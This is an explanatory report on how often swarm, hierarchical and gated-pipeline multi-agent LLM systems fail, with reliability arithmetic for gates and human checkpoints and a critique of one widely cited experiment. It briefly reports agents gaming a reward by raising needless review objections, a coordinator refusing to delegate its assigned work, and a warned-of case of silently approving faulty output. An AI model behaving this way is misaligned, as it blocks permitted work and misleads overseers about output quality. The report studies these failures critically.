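# How Often Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail: Swarm, Hierarchical and Gated-Pipeline Designs, and What Human Checkpoints Change

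## The three designs, human checkpoints and what counts as a failure

A multi-agent LLM system is software in which two or more agents work together on one task. Each agent is built on a large language model (LLM), the kind of model behind chat assistants. People use these systems for programming, web research and office work. Engineers mostly organise them in one of three ways. In a swarm, the agents are peers and coordinate without a controller. In a hierarchical design, a coordinating agent splits the task, delegates the parts and combines the results. In a gated pipeline, the work goes through a fixed sequence of stages and has to pass a check, called a gate, before the next stage begins. Published failure rates for these designs run from near zero to 100 percent, partly because studies count different things as failures.

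### Agents and the single-agent baseline

An agent is a language model that works in a loop, without a preset order of steps. It reads the task, chooses an action (search the web, edit a file, run a test), reads the result, and chooses again until it finishes or runs out of budget. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) reserves "workflow" for a predefined chain of model calls. By that standard, a pipeline is a multi-agent system only if agents choose their own actions within its stages.

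An agent chooses its next action based on its context, which is the instructions, messages, files and tool results in front of the model. A single agent keeps the whole history of a job in one context, but a team can't. Its agents must condense what they know into messages to one another, which loses information. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) call this a "coordination tax" in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. However, a team can explore several lines of work at once.

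Several agents may or may not be a better choice than one for a given job, though some definitions assume they are. Google Cloud's *Choose a design pattern for your agentic AI system* describes a multi-agent system as one that solves a problem a single agent can't easily manage. But Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* warns that people often use several agents where one would perform better. Researchers therefore compare the team with a single-agent baseline, which is one agent with the same task, model and tools.

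A fair baseline also needs the same budget as the team. Kim and colleagues matched the maximum total number of iterations, so each team member got fewer and the single agent got proportionally more. Without a rule like this, a team may win only because it used more computing.

One run per design isn't enough to measure how often it fails, because the same agent can succeed in one run and fail in the next on identical input. *InconLens* (Yan, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for debugging this inconsistency.

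### One job in three designs

Suppose a customer wants a small web service with a login page where users sign in with an email address and a password. The job needs a database table, server code that checks passwords, and the page itself. The important detail is that five wrong passwords in a row lock the account for fifteen minutes.

A single agent would read the request and build the parts one after another, with the rule in its context throughout. On a long job it may still lose track of the rule, because agents can "forget" early instructions as the context fills. Reid and colleagues list this among the ordinary weaknesses.

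In the hierarchical design, a coordinator receives the whole request and writes separate assignments for three workers, who build the database, the server and the page. Each worker sees its own assignment and little else. If the coordinator includes the lockout rule in the server assignment but omits it from the page assignment, the server will reject the sixth attempt and the page will have no message to show. The page worker followed its assignment and can't notice the gap, because workers generally don't see the full task. For this reason, Reid and colleagues treat the coordinator's limits as limits on the whole system. Only the coordinator can fix the problem, and only if it examines the finished parts together instead of relying on the workers' reports.

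In a swarm of three peers, every agent gets the full request, including the rule. No agent has an authoritative division of labour, so the peers have to work one out as they go, and each sees only as much of the others' work as they have sent or left behind. Two of them may both write the password check, or the page may send a field named "email" to a server that expects "username", and nobody notices until someone runs the whole program. But any peer that reads another's code can compare it with the request and spot a missing lockout rule. Reid and colleagues caution that agents in a swarm are prone to groupthink and to reinforcing one another's fabrications, so the extra reviewers may help less than their number suggests.

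A gated pipeline would begin with an agent that turns the request into a written specification. Other agents would then design the service, write the code and test it, with a gate after each stage. In the simplest version, each agent receives only the previous stage's output. If the specification omits the lockout rule, the first gate can catch the omission by comparing the specification with the customer's request. The later gates compare the code with the specification and pass the work because the two match.

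A gate can be a test, an agent or a person. Jeremy McEntire, the engineering manager who wrote *The Organizational Physics of Multi-Agent AI* (2026), modelled his pipeline on a corporate software organisation. In Pulse 2.0's *Interview With Jeremy McEntire About The Organizational Physics Of Multi-Agent AI*, he lists the stages as diagnose, decompose, architect, review, implement, test and verify, with specialised agents at each stage and a gatekeeping review between stages. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* describes a smaller design, the "generator-verifier" pair, in which one agent produces output and another checks it.

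Gates can also send work back. In an example architecture from Google Cloud, an evaluator agent reviews another agent's output, and if it is unsatisfactory, a further agent improves the prompt and the work starts again. The cycle ends when the output is satisfactory or the system reaches a maximum number of iterations. In the second case the output may still be unsatisfactory, so a pipeline that moves on after the last allowed attempt has a weaker gate than one that stops, even if their diagrams look the same.

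### What people call a swarm

The word covers at least three arrangements, and they lose information in different places.

Some swarms consist of peers that exchange messages. In this arrangement, which Kim and colleagues call decentralized, every agent can reach every other, and they debate in rounds until they reach consensus. A swarm of *n* agents has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, which is six for four agents and 45 for ten, whereas a coordinator needs only one link to each worker. Anthropic's *Async Multi-Agent Orchestration with Claude* shows how the messaging works in a fixed team where every agent has an inbox.

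In other swarms, agents exchange no messages and share only files, reacting to the work they find there. These swarms are called stigmergic, a term biologists use for ants that coordinate through the trails they leave. McEntire's swarm works this way, with eight agents running at the same time on shared artifacts. In the login job, the server agent would find the database table in a file and build on it, with no warning that the database agent is about to rename a column. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) lists stale reads, conflicting writes and unclear ownership as the typical problems when agents coordinate through roles, messages and shared artifacts. An access rule that stops one agent from overwriting another's file helps with some of these problems, but it protects only the operations it covers, so it would not stop the server agent from reading the table just before the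 column is renamed.

The agents in Kim and colleagues' "independent" system never coordinate. Each works alone, and an aggregator joins their outputs end to end without comparing them or taking a vote. Kim and colleagues left out voting, which can throw out a wrong answer, to isolate the effect of working in parallel from any correction of errors. This design makes little sense for a login page, because the customer would get several versions, but it suits questions where more material is better. Its failure rate is evidence about parallel work without checking, and very weak evidence about peers that talk to each other.

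Reid and colleagues describe a decentralised setting in which an HR agent, a finance agent and an IT agent each have an ongoing job and coordinate occasionally. These agents don't share a single task, so they don't meet the definition of a multi-agent system used in the comparisons below.

### How the labels in papers match the designs

Papers rarely use the words swarm, hierarchy and pipeline consistently, and some use a familiar word in an unexpected sense. *When Messages Go Wrong* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests multi-agent systems by losing, delaying and corrupting messages between agents. Its "flat" system is a chain of agents with no peers, plus a branch that carries the worker's evidence straight to the final decision. A reader who takes "flat" to mean "swarm" will wrongly attribute the effects of that branch to swarms.

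| Label | What it refers to | Nearest design | How good the match is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decentralized | Peers that message each other directly (Kim and colleagues; Yan and colleagues) | Swarm | Close |
| Independent | Agents that work alone, with their outputs joined at the end (Kim and colleagues) | Swarm | Loose: no coordination takes place |
| Shared message pool | A common space that agents read and write when they like (Yan and colleagues) | Swarm | Fair: the pool may hold messages as well as work |
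| Centralized, orchestrated | One agent directs the others (Kim and colleagues; Reid and colleagues) | Hierarchical | Close, though Kim's coordinator also acts as a gate |
| Hierarchical | Several levels of control (Yan and colleagues), or one supervisor with one worker (Zhou and colleagues) | Hierarchical | Loose in the second case: a lone worker leaves nothing to divide |
| Sequential | Planner, worker, verifier and decision in a line (Zhou and colleagues) | Gated pipeline | Fair: one verifier, with no gate after the earlier stages |
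| Flat | The same line plus a direct branch from worker to decision (Zhou and colleagues) | Gated pipeline with a bypass | Loose, and easy to mistake for a swarm |

Kim and colleagues also test a "hybrid" between a hierarchy and a swarm, in which a coordinator's workers may send each other a limited number of messages. They use "sequential" to describe tasks in which each step depends on the one before.

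### Where a person can step in

A human checkpoint is a point at which the run waits for a person to approve, correct or stop it. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) contrasts an advisory review, in which the system can carry on after a reviewer records a rejection, with an effective gate, which ties the decision to whatever controls the next step. The Google Cloud architecture above lets people intervene "when necessary", which counts as a checkpoint only if the run stops and waits for them.

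Checkpoints differ mainly in where they sit, since the position determines what the person gets to see.

A checkpoint on the specification or plan comes before any code is written. The customer reads the specification for the login page, notices that the lockout rule is missing, and adds it in one sentence. Corrections take little work at this point, but the reviewer can't check the code yet, and a sound plan can still turn into bad code. A hierarchy or a pipeline usually produces a document that somebody can approve, but a swarm may never write one.

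A checkpoint before an irreversible action pauses a step, such as running a script that alters the live table of users, until a person approves it. Someone has to list these actions beforehand, and the software has to intercept them. This guards against damage more than against poor work, because an agent can build a useless login page without taking any of the listed actions.

The agent can also stop and ask a person a question. For example, it might do so when the customer wants a lock after five attempts but the company's security policy requires one after three. People like this arrangement because it takes up their time only when there is a question. However, it depends on the agent detecting its own uncertainty, so an agent that is wrong but shows no sign of doubt will never trigger the checkpoint.

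The last checkpoint is review of the finished output, where a person tries the page or reads the code before it goes live. The reviewer could in principle still find every mistake, but in practice sees the result and little of how it was produced. Jarmak opens with a case in which the tests pass and a reviewer looks at a compact summary of the changes, but the record may not show whether the reviewer saw the riskiest decisions.

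### Five quantities published as failure rates

The simplest measure of failure is the share of runs that miss a stated success criterion. Kim and colleagues write it as *E* = 1 − *P*, where *P* is the fraction of tasks that the system resolves. For some tasks, Zhou and colleagues also require that the expected evidence reached the final decision, so a run with the right answer can still count as a failure.

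Missing rubric points are the points a piece of work did not earn out of a fixed maximum. McEntire scored each design's attempt at a single programming task on a 28-point rubric. A system that earned 21 points would miss 25 percent of them, but we couldn't conclude from that score that it fails one time in four. The two are easy to confuse, as when the interviewer for Pulse 2.0 asked McEntire about "28 tasks".

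A loss relative to a baseline is the drop in performance as a fraction of the baseline's performance. Suppose a single agent solves 50 percent of tasks and a team solves 40 percent. The team's loss is 20 percent and its failure rate is 60 percent. Dividing that failure rate by the single agent's gives 1.2, a ratio Kim and colleagues call task-level error amplification. (They also publish a "trace-level" amplification factor, which estimates the extra computing that coordination failures cause and does not count wrong answers.) Zhou and colleagues instead use each system as its own baseline. They take the faulted runs whose undisturbed counterpart succeeded and report the fraction that fail. This measure, which they call clean-conditional loss, excludes every task the system failed even when undisturbed.

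The share of failures by type is the fraction of known failures that have a given cause or feature. Because it excludes successful runs, it can be high even in a system that rarely fails. Zhou and colleagues' silent-failure rate is one such share. It is the fraction of failures in which the run continued with no immediate sign of trouble. This is somewhat broader than the usual definition of a silent failure, which is a wrong result that the system reports as a success.

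The cancellation rate is the share of projects that organisations abandoned for any reason. Headlines such as SoftwareSeni's *Why Forty Percent of Multi-Agent AI Projects Fail* count projects rather than runs. A company may drop a login service because it cost too much, even though it worked in every run, or keep a bad one for years.

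## What reliability arithmetic predicts

Elementary probability gives an expected failure rate for each design before anyone runs it. These rates depend on assumptions that often don't hold for real agents, but they still show which quantities determine whether an extra agent or check is worth adding.

### A chain of steps

Suppose a job takes *n* steps, each step succeeds with probability *p*, and one failed step spoils the job. If steps fail independently, the job succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ. A ten-step job therefore succeeds about 60 percent of the time when each step is 95 percent reliable. Longer jobs need much more reliable steps to succeed as often. In *The Six Sigma Agent*, Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026) calculate that a hundred-step job succeeds 36.6 percent of the time when each step is 99 percent reliable, and about 90 percent of the time when each step is 99.9 percent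 reliable.

The formula also applies to a single agent working through steps. Splitting the job among several agents changes the formula's result only if it changes *n* or *p*. Handoffs add steps that can go wrong, but an agent with a short context may do each step better.

*p*ⁿ is too pessimistic when failures cluster on hard jobs, because it assumes that steps fail independently. Suppose half the jobs never fail a step and the other half succeed at 0.9 per step. The average step succeeds 95 percent of the time, so *p*ⁿ predicts that 60 percent of ten-step jobs will succeed, but 67 percent do. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) reports a small effect in this direction for a single agent balancing ledgers. The agent did 4 points better than the product of its step success rates on ledgers of 20 transactions, and 5 points better on ledgers of 50.

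### What a gate does to the chain

The next model adds a gate after every step. The gate rejects a share *d* of bad work and a share *f* of good work. The agent gets one retry after a rejection, and a second rejection halts the run.

An attempt gets through as good work with probability *s* = *p*(1 − *f*). The gate rejects an attempt, rightly or wrongly, with probability *pf* + (1 − *p*)*d*, and the retry then has the same chance *s* as the first attempt. Per-step success is therefore

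*s* + [*pf* + (1 − *p*)*d*]*s*.

With *p* = 0.95 and *d* = 0.8, ten steps come out as follows.

| Ten steps at *p* = 0.95 | Succeeds | Finishes with a flaw | Halts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 59.9% | 40.1% | 0% |
| Gate, *d* = 0.8, *f* = 0 | 88.6% | 9.8% | 1.6% |
| Gate, *d* = 0.8, *f* = 0.3 | 28.2% | 4.5% | 67.3% |

Gates that catch bad work equally well can therefore lead to failure rates of 11 percent or 72 percent. The difference comes entirely from how often they reject good work, and even a modest *f* matters because nearly all the work at every step is good. With these values, a gate does more harm than good once *f* passes about 16 percent. That limit falls to about 8 percent at *p* = 0.99, because better agents leave less bad work to catch.

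But the bad gate greatly reduces silent failures, cutting the share of runs that finish with a hidden flaw from 40 percent to under 5 percent. That may well be worth halting two runs in three for a script that alters a live table of users, but it almost certainly isn't for a draft login page.

McEntire's pipeline had gates at both extremes. He told Pulse 2.0 in an interview that code review rejected work four times and raised 69 objections, none of which identified a verifiable error, so these rejections count only toward *f*. He also described nine verification stages that each passed "zero out of zero" tests, so their *d* was zero.

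Anchan and Sen use this formula with *f* = 0 and add a correction for blind spots that the worker and checker share. If half the worker's errors come from shared blind spots, a nominal *d* of 0.8 becomes an effective 0.4, and the ten-step success rate drops from 89 to 73 percent. This is a reason to distrust a gate that is the same model with a different prompt. Anchan and Sen suspect that a checker with a fresh context shares fewer errors than an agent rereading its own work, though they call this plausible but not established.

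### A person as the gate

A human checkpoint has its own *d* and *f* in the formula. Someone who approves everything unread has *d* = 0 and *f* = 0, which leaves the ten-step job at 60 percent. A customer who knows what she asked for might have a high *d* and a low *f*, at least for the parts she can judge.

People rarely review every step, and reviewing only one usually helps little. Suppose a reviewer catches 80 percent of flaws and raises no false alarms (*d* = 0.8, *f* = 0). Placing her after one of the ten steps raises success from 60 to only 62 percent, unless that step is much more error-prone than the rest. Placing her at the end, where she can order one complete rerun, raises it to 79 percent. This assumes that she spots a flaw in the whole as easily as a flaw in one step, which is generous for a large piece of software.

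A reviewer can also repair the work instead of sending it back. If the repair always succeeds, per-step success becomes *p* + (1 − *p*)*d*. The값 *f* no longer affects it, because a needless rejection only takes up the reviewer's time. With the numbers above, ten steps succeed 90 percent of the time even at *f* = 0.3, compared with 28 percent when the reviewer can only reject. A study of human checkpoints therefore has to record what the reviewer was allowed to do.

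### A swarm as redundancy

A swarm could reduce errors by having several agents attempt the same task and outvote each other's mistakes. Patel and colleagues calculate that if five independent agents each err 5 percent of the time, a majority of them err only 0.116 percent of the time.

This arithmetic assumes that agents err independently. Patel and colleagues, who work at the agent company Lyzr, also give a formula for correlated errors. With probability *ρ* all agents are right or wrong together, and otherwise they err independently, so the error rate is (1 − *ρ*) times the independent rate plus *ρ* times the error rate of one agent. They put *ρ* at about 0.4 for copies of one model and 0.08 for a mix of model families. By their formula, five copies of one model err about 2 percent of the time and a mixed group of five about 0.5 percent. Adding agents to the mixed group hardly helps, because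 shared errors alone contribute 0.08 × 0.05, or 0.4 percent. That is 4,000 errors per million, yet they report 3.4 per million for their system. They also claim that it tolerates a correlation of 0.99, at which their formula gives an error rate of almost 5 percent, about the same as for one agent.

Other measurements suggest that mixing models adds little independence. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models, now old, on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with a third by chance, and the more accurate models agreed more in their errors. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.591 between different small models on rough numerical estimates. *N* estimates with correlation *ρ*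 are worth *N*/(1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones, so at that correlation thirty estimates are worth about 1.65 independent ones.

The second condition is being able to recognise the right answer when an agent produces it. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested fifteen models. For 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one model answered correctly. A majority vote of the models was correct on only 84.3 percent, below the best single model's 90.5 percent.

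A selector that judges the answers could in principle do better than a vote. Let *r* be the probability that it picks the right answer when at least one agent has it. If five independent agents are each right 95 percent of the time, at least one of them is almost always right, so the system succeeds at a rate of about *r*. With an *r* of 0.8, the system is right about 80 percent of the time, which is worse than a single agent. This estimate is a bit pessimistic, since a selector can hardly go wrong when all five agree. A good test suite has a high *r*, so redundancy suits code with good tests better than it suits open-ended research.

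Redundancy can work very well under the right conditions. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a puzzle split into single steps with a vote on each one, where an answer must lead by a set number of votes to win. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. However, each step has one definite answer, and Anchan and Sen point out that the agents pass on the complete state of the puzzle, so almost nothing is lost between steps.

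None of this applies to peers that divide the work, as in the login job. If four peers each build a part and every pair has to agree on an interface, there are six interfaces to get right. If each interface has a 95 percent chance of being right, all six will be right 74 percent of the time, not counting mistakes inside the parts.

### A hierarchy and its critical node

As defined in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026), the coordinator both splits the task and combines the results, so it has at least two chances to make the job fail. If each of these steps and each of three workers succeeds with probability 0.95, the job succeeds with probability 0.95⁵, or 77 percent. Perfect workers would raise this only to 90 percent.

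The coordinator's steps count no more than a worker's when the step reliabilities are multiplied, but they are critical because the workers never see the full request and so can't correct the coordinator's errors. The coordinator can correct theirs. If it catches 80 percent of the workers' errors, rejects no good work and allows one retry, the system's reliability rises to 87 percent. Adding workers doesn't make up for the coordinator's errors either. If the assignment omits the lockout rule, five workers will all omit it, and their unanimous vote won't reveal the omission.

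The best argument for having a person review the coordinator's plan is that a planning error, unlike a worker's error, may not get a second chance of being caught. The formula misses this difference because it treats that checkpoint like any other.

### The data processing inequality

McEntire claims that coordination loses information that no later stage can restore, which is a stronger claim than any of these products. He bases it on the data processing inequality, a standard theorem of information theory that processing a message cannot add information about its source.

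Let *Y* be the right answer, *C* everything the first agent knows, and *M* the message it writes. If the agent writes *M* from *C* alone, then *I*(*Y*; *C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *M*), where *I* measures how much information one quantity gives about another. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) infer that the lowest error rate achievable from *C* is never higher than the lowest achievable from *M*. An agent with *C* could write the same message and then do whatever its receiver would have done.

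McEntire applies this to each stage of a team's work on a specification, from decomposition to verification. In his analysis, the hierarchical design keeps about 26 percent of the "specification intent" after six stages, while the single agent keeps 86 percent. If every stage of the hierarchical design lost the same share, each would pass on about 80 percent of what it received.

Those percentages come from a model, not from the inequality, which guarantees only that the loss is never negative. According to the abstract of *The Organizational Physics of Multi-Agent AI*, McEntire calibrated the model against experimental data, so the percentages can't independently support that experiment's results. They also aren't failure rates, because losing the lockout rule is enough to fail the job even though it is a small part of the login specification.

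### Where the inequality stops applying

*When Do Multi-Agent Systems Help?* (Yu, Zhou et al., 2026) proves that a team whose agents pass on their full context can reproduce any single agent exactly, with no loss. The loss comes from compressing the messages, not from the number of agents.

More importantly, the theorem covers only stages that work from the previous message alone, and many useful stages have another input. An agent that starts the real server and submits the login form learns that the server expects "username", even if no message mentioned it. Sometimes a perfect reasoner could have deduced the test result from the code. The test then adds nothing in the theorem's sense, but it still reveals something a language model would have missed. A gate that compares the code with the customer's original request can recover the lockout rule after it has been dropped from the specification.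 A customer at a checkpoint knows things about her own wishes that no agent in the chain has seen.

Anchan and Sen report a theorem by Ao and colleagues that includes this condition: a delegated network can't beat a central decision maker with the same information if no new outside signals arrive. McEntire recommends replacing opinion-based review with tests written from definitions fixed in advance, which fits the theorem better than his broad claim does. A single agent can also run tests and reread the request, so the need for outside information is a reason to add a check but not, by itself, another agent.

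There is some direct evidence that going back to the source helps. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) examines chains in which each agent writes a note for the next. Much of the loss arose because each agent based its note on the previous one. When agents wrote their notes from the full record, with the same 300-character limit, the two strongest models recovered 70 and 82 percent of the loss in the settings where it was largest.

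The argument for a single agent also assumes that it uses everything in its context, and Tran and Kiela say plainly that real models don't. Once an agent misses part of what it holds, the inequality no longer ranks it above a team with short, clean messages. (Receivers have the same weakness: *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) reports that models can struggle to use even a complete message.)

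Anchan and Sen measured how large this effect can get, using gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, on 100 ledgers at each length. The single agent got 2.7 percent of its steps wrong while its context was under 2,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read) and 71 percent once it passed 36,000. A chain of fresh agents, each handling five transactions and leaving a note for the next, reached the exact final balance more often at every length: 64 percent of the time against 49 percent for 20 transactions, 18 against 4 for 50, and 10 against 0 for 100. From separate measurements, Anchan and Sen had estimated that the chain would become more accurate than the single agent at about ten transactions, but they didn't test ledgers that short. A stronger model might stay accurate over much longer contexts. In 18 comparisons across three models, Yu and colleagues found that the stronger ones gained less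 from shortened contexts and lost more when a message left something out.

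## The experiment behind the 36, 68 and 100 percent figures

The most widely repeated failure rates for these designs are 36 percent for a hierarchy, 68 percent for a swarm and 100 percent for a gated pipeline. All three come from one experiment, which McEntire describes in the preprint *The Organizational Physics of Multi-Agent AI* (version 2, March 2026). His fullest public account suggests that each design built the same piece of software, perhaps only once, and that the figures are the percentage of rubric points it missed, so they are probably not failure rates.

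### The set-up

The task was to build a backend, the part of an application that runs on servers, out of seven small services. McEntire told Pulse 2.0 that he gave every design the same model, $50 budget and scoring rubric, and that he fixed the rubric before seeing the code. Neither the interview nor the press coverage identifies the model or the scorer.

The four designs were a single agent, a hierarchy, the eight-agent stigmergic swarm and the gated pipeline. The pipeline was the most elaborate, with six mechanisms that McEntire added to handle problems he expected. One separated factual review objections from matters of taste, and another detected agents going back and forth.

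He expected these problems because he believes organisations fail mainly through people having to condense what they know before passing it on, and that ego and office politics have little to do with it. He reasoned that if agents arranged like a company failed in the same ways with no people present, that would confirm his theory.

### Points, tasks or attempts

| Design | Result out of 28 | Share missed |
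|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 28 | 0% |
| Hierarchy | 18 (worked out from the percentage) | 36% |
| Swarm | 9 (worked out from the percentage) | 68% |
| Gated pipeline | 0 | 100% |

Published accounts disagree about what the number 28 counts. The IT magazine CIO reported in *True multi-agent collaboration doesn’t work* (2026) that the single agent succeeded in 28 out of 28 attempts and the hierarchy failed "36% of the time". Genetic Engineering and Biotechnology News (GEN) described 28 programming tasks, of which the hierarchy completed 64 percent and the swarm 32 percent. McEntire also uses the word "tasks" in his article *Your Agentic AI Is Recreating the Meetings It Was Supposed to Replace*. But in the interview he describes one task and a rubric, and says that the single agent "scored 28/28".

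The interview is the most detailed account, and it fits best with the 28 being points rather than tasks or attempts. In it, McEntire says that all four designs had the same task. He also gives a single sum for what the pipeline spent and describes a single course of events for each design, which would be odd if he had run each one 28 times. The percentages can't settle the question, because 10 out of 28 is 36 percent under all three readings. Perhaps the rubric had 28 items, four for each service, and people began calling them tasks. That would explain the confusion, but it is a guess.

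The three readings would support very different conclusions. If the pipeline failed in all 28 of 28 attempts, it would almost never manage this job, but if it earned no points in a single attempt, that would be very little evidence of its failure rate. None of these accounts states how many times McEntire ran each design.

The accounts also disagree about how much the pipeline spent. CIO reported that it used up its entire budget on five planning stages, and McEntire's article says it spent the full $50 on planning. When the interviewer for Pulse 2.0 repeated this, McEntire corrected him, saying the pipeline spent $1.90, less than 4 percent of its budget. The correction is more specific and more likely to be right.

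Other sites have since repeated the story. OODA Loop's *True multi-agent collaboration doesn’t work* reproduces CIO's opening, and Observatory Agent Phenomenology repeats the phrase "28 out of 28 attempts". A reader who searches for the failure rates of agent teams will therefore find several pages that seem to agree, but they all rely on the same experiment.

### What went wrong in each design

The hierarchy's coordinator refused to delegate. McEntire calls this rational because the coordinator recognised that splitting the work would create interfaces that might not match. If the refusal was complete, the hierarchy was in effect a second single agent with a coordinator's instructions, yet it scored ten points lower than the first. McEntire attributes the gap to information lost between coordination stages, but that can't explain it if there were hardly any messages. The coordinator's instructions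 may have lowered its score, or the gap may be ordinary variation between two runs. Running the single agent several times would have shown how large that variation is.

The swarm divided up the work, but the services it produced had incompatible interfaces at every boundary. This is the "email" and "username" mistake from the login job, repeated across a whole backend. Nine points out of 28 is a generous score, because a rubric can reward a service that works on its own, while a customer who needs the services to work together would have had nothing usable. If the test had been whether the backend works, this run would very likely have counted as a complete failure, so the 68 percent understates the problem in this case.

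The pipeline never wrote any code. Its agents went through five planning stages, in which they decomposed the problem, analysed interfaces and compared architectures, but they never settled on a plan. McEntire says each step looked sensible on its own. He doesn't explain what ended the run. More than $48 of the budget was left, so it was presumably some limit or halting rule in the software. With a different rule, the same agents might have started coding from an imperfect plan and earned some points, or they might have kept planning until the money ran out.

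The pipeline that scored zero produced no code, so its failure was easy to notice. McEntire warned GEN about a silent failure, in which such a system in a drug factory might clear a faulty batch because the paperwork looked right. He said the pipeline in his study had behaved in exactly this way, but the one that scored zero approved nothing that anyone could have shipped. Other runs match his warning most closely.

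### The other pipeline runs

McEntire also ran a pipeline on a complex backend task and on a simpler chess engine. He calls these studies earlier and GEN calls them subsequent, but both accounts treat them as separate from the comparison of four designs. That separation matters more than the order because the best-known details of his work seem to come from these studies.

The 69 subjective objections, for instance, came from code reviews in other runs, since the pipeline that scored zero wrote no code to review. The nine verification stages that passed "zero out of zero" tests probably belong to other runs too, because verification comes after implementation. So, probably, does an incident in which two escalations arrived 28 seconds apart, one rejecting a component and the other forcing its approval. In the interview, McEntire describes all of these as things the pipeline did, so a reader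 could easily mistake them for events in a single run.

McEntire's article also reports that the agents rejected 87 percent of submissions. That figure must include reviews beyond the four code-review rejections, because four is not 87 percent of any whole number. The other reviews may have been of plans, but the article doesn't identify them.

In these runs, the mechanism for separating facts from taste correctly identified the objections as subjective but didn't stop them from delaying the work. GEN also reports that adding such mechanisms caused the problems they were meant to prevent. Testing that claim would require running the same pipeline without the mechanisms, and nobody describes such a run. The mechanisms may have made the pipeline's problems worse, or they may have reduced them.

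A simpler explanation for the objections, found in the interview, is that the system rewarded reviewers for finding them. It also scored code on seven proxy measures, none of which tested whether the code did its job. McEntire treats this as an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being good once people aim at it. He counts it as evidence that coordination fails for structural reasons, but a designer could simply change the reward.

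### Whether coordination is to blame

The single agent got full marks, so no team could have done better. A task that one agent can comfortably handle can reveal the drawbacks of coordination but not its benefits. Teams have the most to offer on tasks too large for one agent's context, which this one evidently wasn't. McEntire himself presents the single agent's result as applying to "bounded, well-defined tasks".

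The equal $50 budgets also don't ensure that each design had the same chance to succeed, because the pipeline stopped at $1.90. The public accounts don't give the other designs' spending.

McEntire told CIO that agents fail more often as their number and the complexity of their organisation increase. The experiment can't separate those two influences because its designs differed at once in who directed the work, how agents communicated, what checks they had to pass and how many agents there were. Showing an effect of team size would require a comparison such as swarms of two, four and eight agents on the same backend.

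*The Organizational Physics of Multi-Agent AI* gives figures for team size, but they measure coordination overhead. When every agent talks to every other, coordination takes 25.5 percent of the effort with three agents and 69.4 percent with fifteen. Both numbers roughly fit a rule in which an agent spends about a sixth as much effort on each other agent as on its own work. With a coordinator in the middle, the share grows by only about half a percent per agent. McEntire infers that better models won't solve the problem, because overhead depends on the number of links and not on capability. In support, the preprint's summary gives a coefficient of variation (a measure of spread) of 0.0000. Token counts from real runs would almost certainly vary at least slightly, so this figure looks more like a property of his formula than a measurement. High overhead also doesn't necessarily mean failure,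 since a team can spend most of its tokens on messages and still deliver a working backend.

McEntire's larger claim is that the dysfunction is "substrate-independent", meaning that it arises in any system that coordinates through summaries, whether people or machines write them. His evidence is that it appeared in agents with no careers or egos to protect. But in his article and his remarks to GEN, he also offers a competing explanation, that AI systems reproduce the habits of organisations because they learned from what organisations write. A model told to act as a reviewer may simply be imitating the design reviews it was trained on. If so, developers could train or instruct the habit away, which they couldn't do with a mathematical law. The experiment doesn't distinguish between the two explanations, because every agent in it was a language model trained on human writing.

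The study's origins also call for caution. McEntire, the sole author, is head of engineering at the vacation-rental company Wander and does this research independently. The preprint lists his affiliation as Cage & Mirror Press, which shares its name with his book *The Cage and the Mirror*. There is no sign that the preprint has been peer reviewed or that anyone else has tried to repeat the experiment. McEntire designed the pipeline, the rubric and the theory the results were supposed to confirm. Although he set the rubric in advance, he could still have built a worse pipeline than someone who wanted it to succeed. None of this means his observations are wrong, and they describe well how such systems can fail, but they are a poor basis for estimating how often that happens.

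### A pipeline by the same author that worked

McEntire's own software is the best reason not to judge pipelines in general by the zero. In *Pact*, by jmcentire (his username on the code-sharing site GitHub), a job passes through fixed phases, much as in the failed pipeline, but most of the gates are tests. Before any agent writes code, the system defines what each component must accept and return, and turns those definitions into tests. An agent then works on its component until the tests pass. No reviewing agent can hold up the work over a matter of taste, and the definitions address the mismatched interfaces that ruined the swarm's backend.

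McEntire reports a benchmark of this system on five problems from the world finals of a university programming contest, using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

| Method | Test cases passed, of 212 | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent, one attempt | 167 (79%) | $0.60 |
| Single agent, up to five attempts | 196 (92%) | $1.26 |
| Pact | 212 (100%) | about $13 |

The 212 here are test cases, so the percentages are again not shares of runs. The single agent with five attempts missed 16 cases, all on one problem about the trailing digits of large numbers, where it passed 31 of 47. It therefore solved four problems completely, while the pipeline solved all five. The single agent kept using an obvious method that was too slow for large inputs, while the pipeline's early phases led it to work out the mathematics first. Planning seems to have made the difference here, although it produced nothing in the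 larger experiment.

The benchmark has weaknesses. It is McEntire's report on software he promotes. The pipeline cost about ten times as much as the single agent with five attempts, and McEntire did not test the single agent on the hard problem with a $13 budget. The table in the documentation labels the Pact run "solo", so it is unclear whether more than one agent took part. McEntire advises users to let one agent build the whole thing if it can do so in a single pass.

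### Where the support for human checkpoints comes from

No person intervened in any of the four designs, so McEntire's experiment offers no evidence about whether human checkpoints help. The CIO article makes a case for them, but it relies on practitioners' remarks, which appear under a heading that describes the results as replicated.

Diptamay Sanyal, an engineer at the security company CrowdStrike, had seen similar problems while building an agent platform at an earlier job. He recommends narrow modules linked in a fixed order, with "human checkpoints built in". Shivanath Devinarayanan of Asymbl, which has more than 150 agents at work, says his team maps each handoff before two agents interact, including what should trigger human review. Shanea Leven, who runs the app-building company Empromptu.ai, calls for strict boundaries and evaluation controls. Nik Kale, an engineer at Cisco, wants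 each agent to deliver to a specification and a thin layer of software to assemble the results, but doesn't mention checkpoints. He points out that agents, unlike people, can't walk over to a colleague's desk to ask what something meant.

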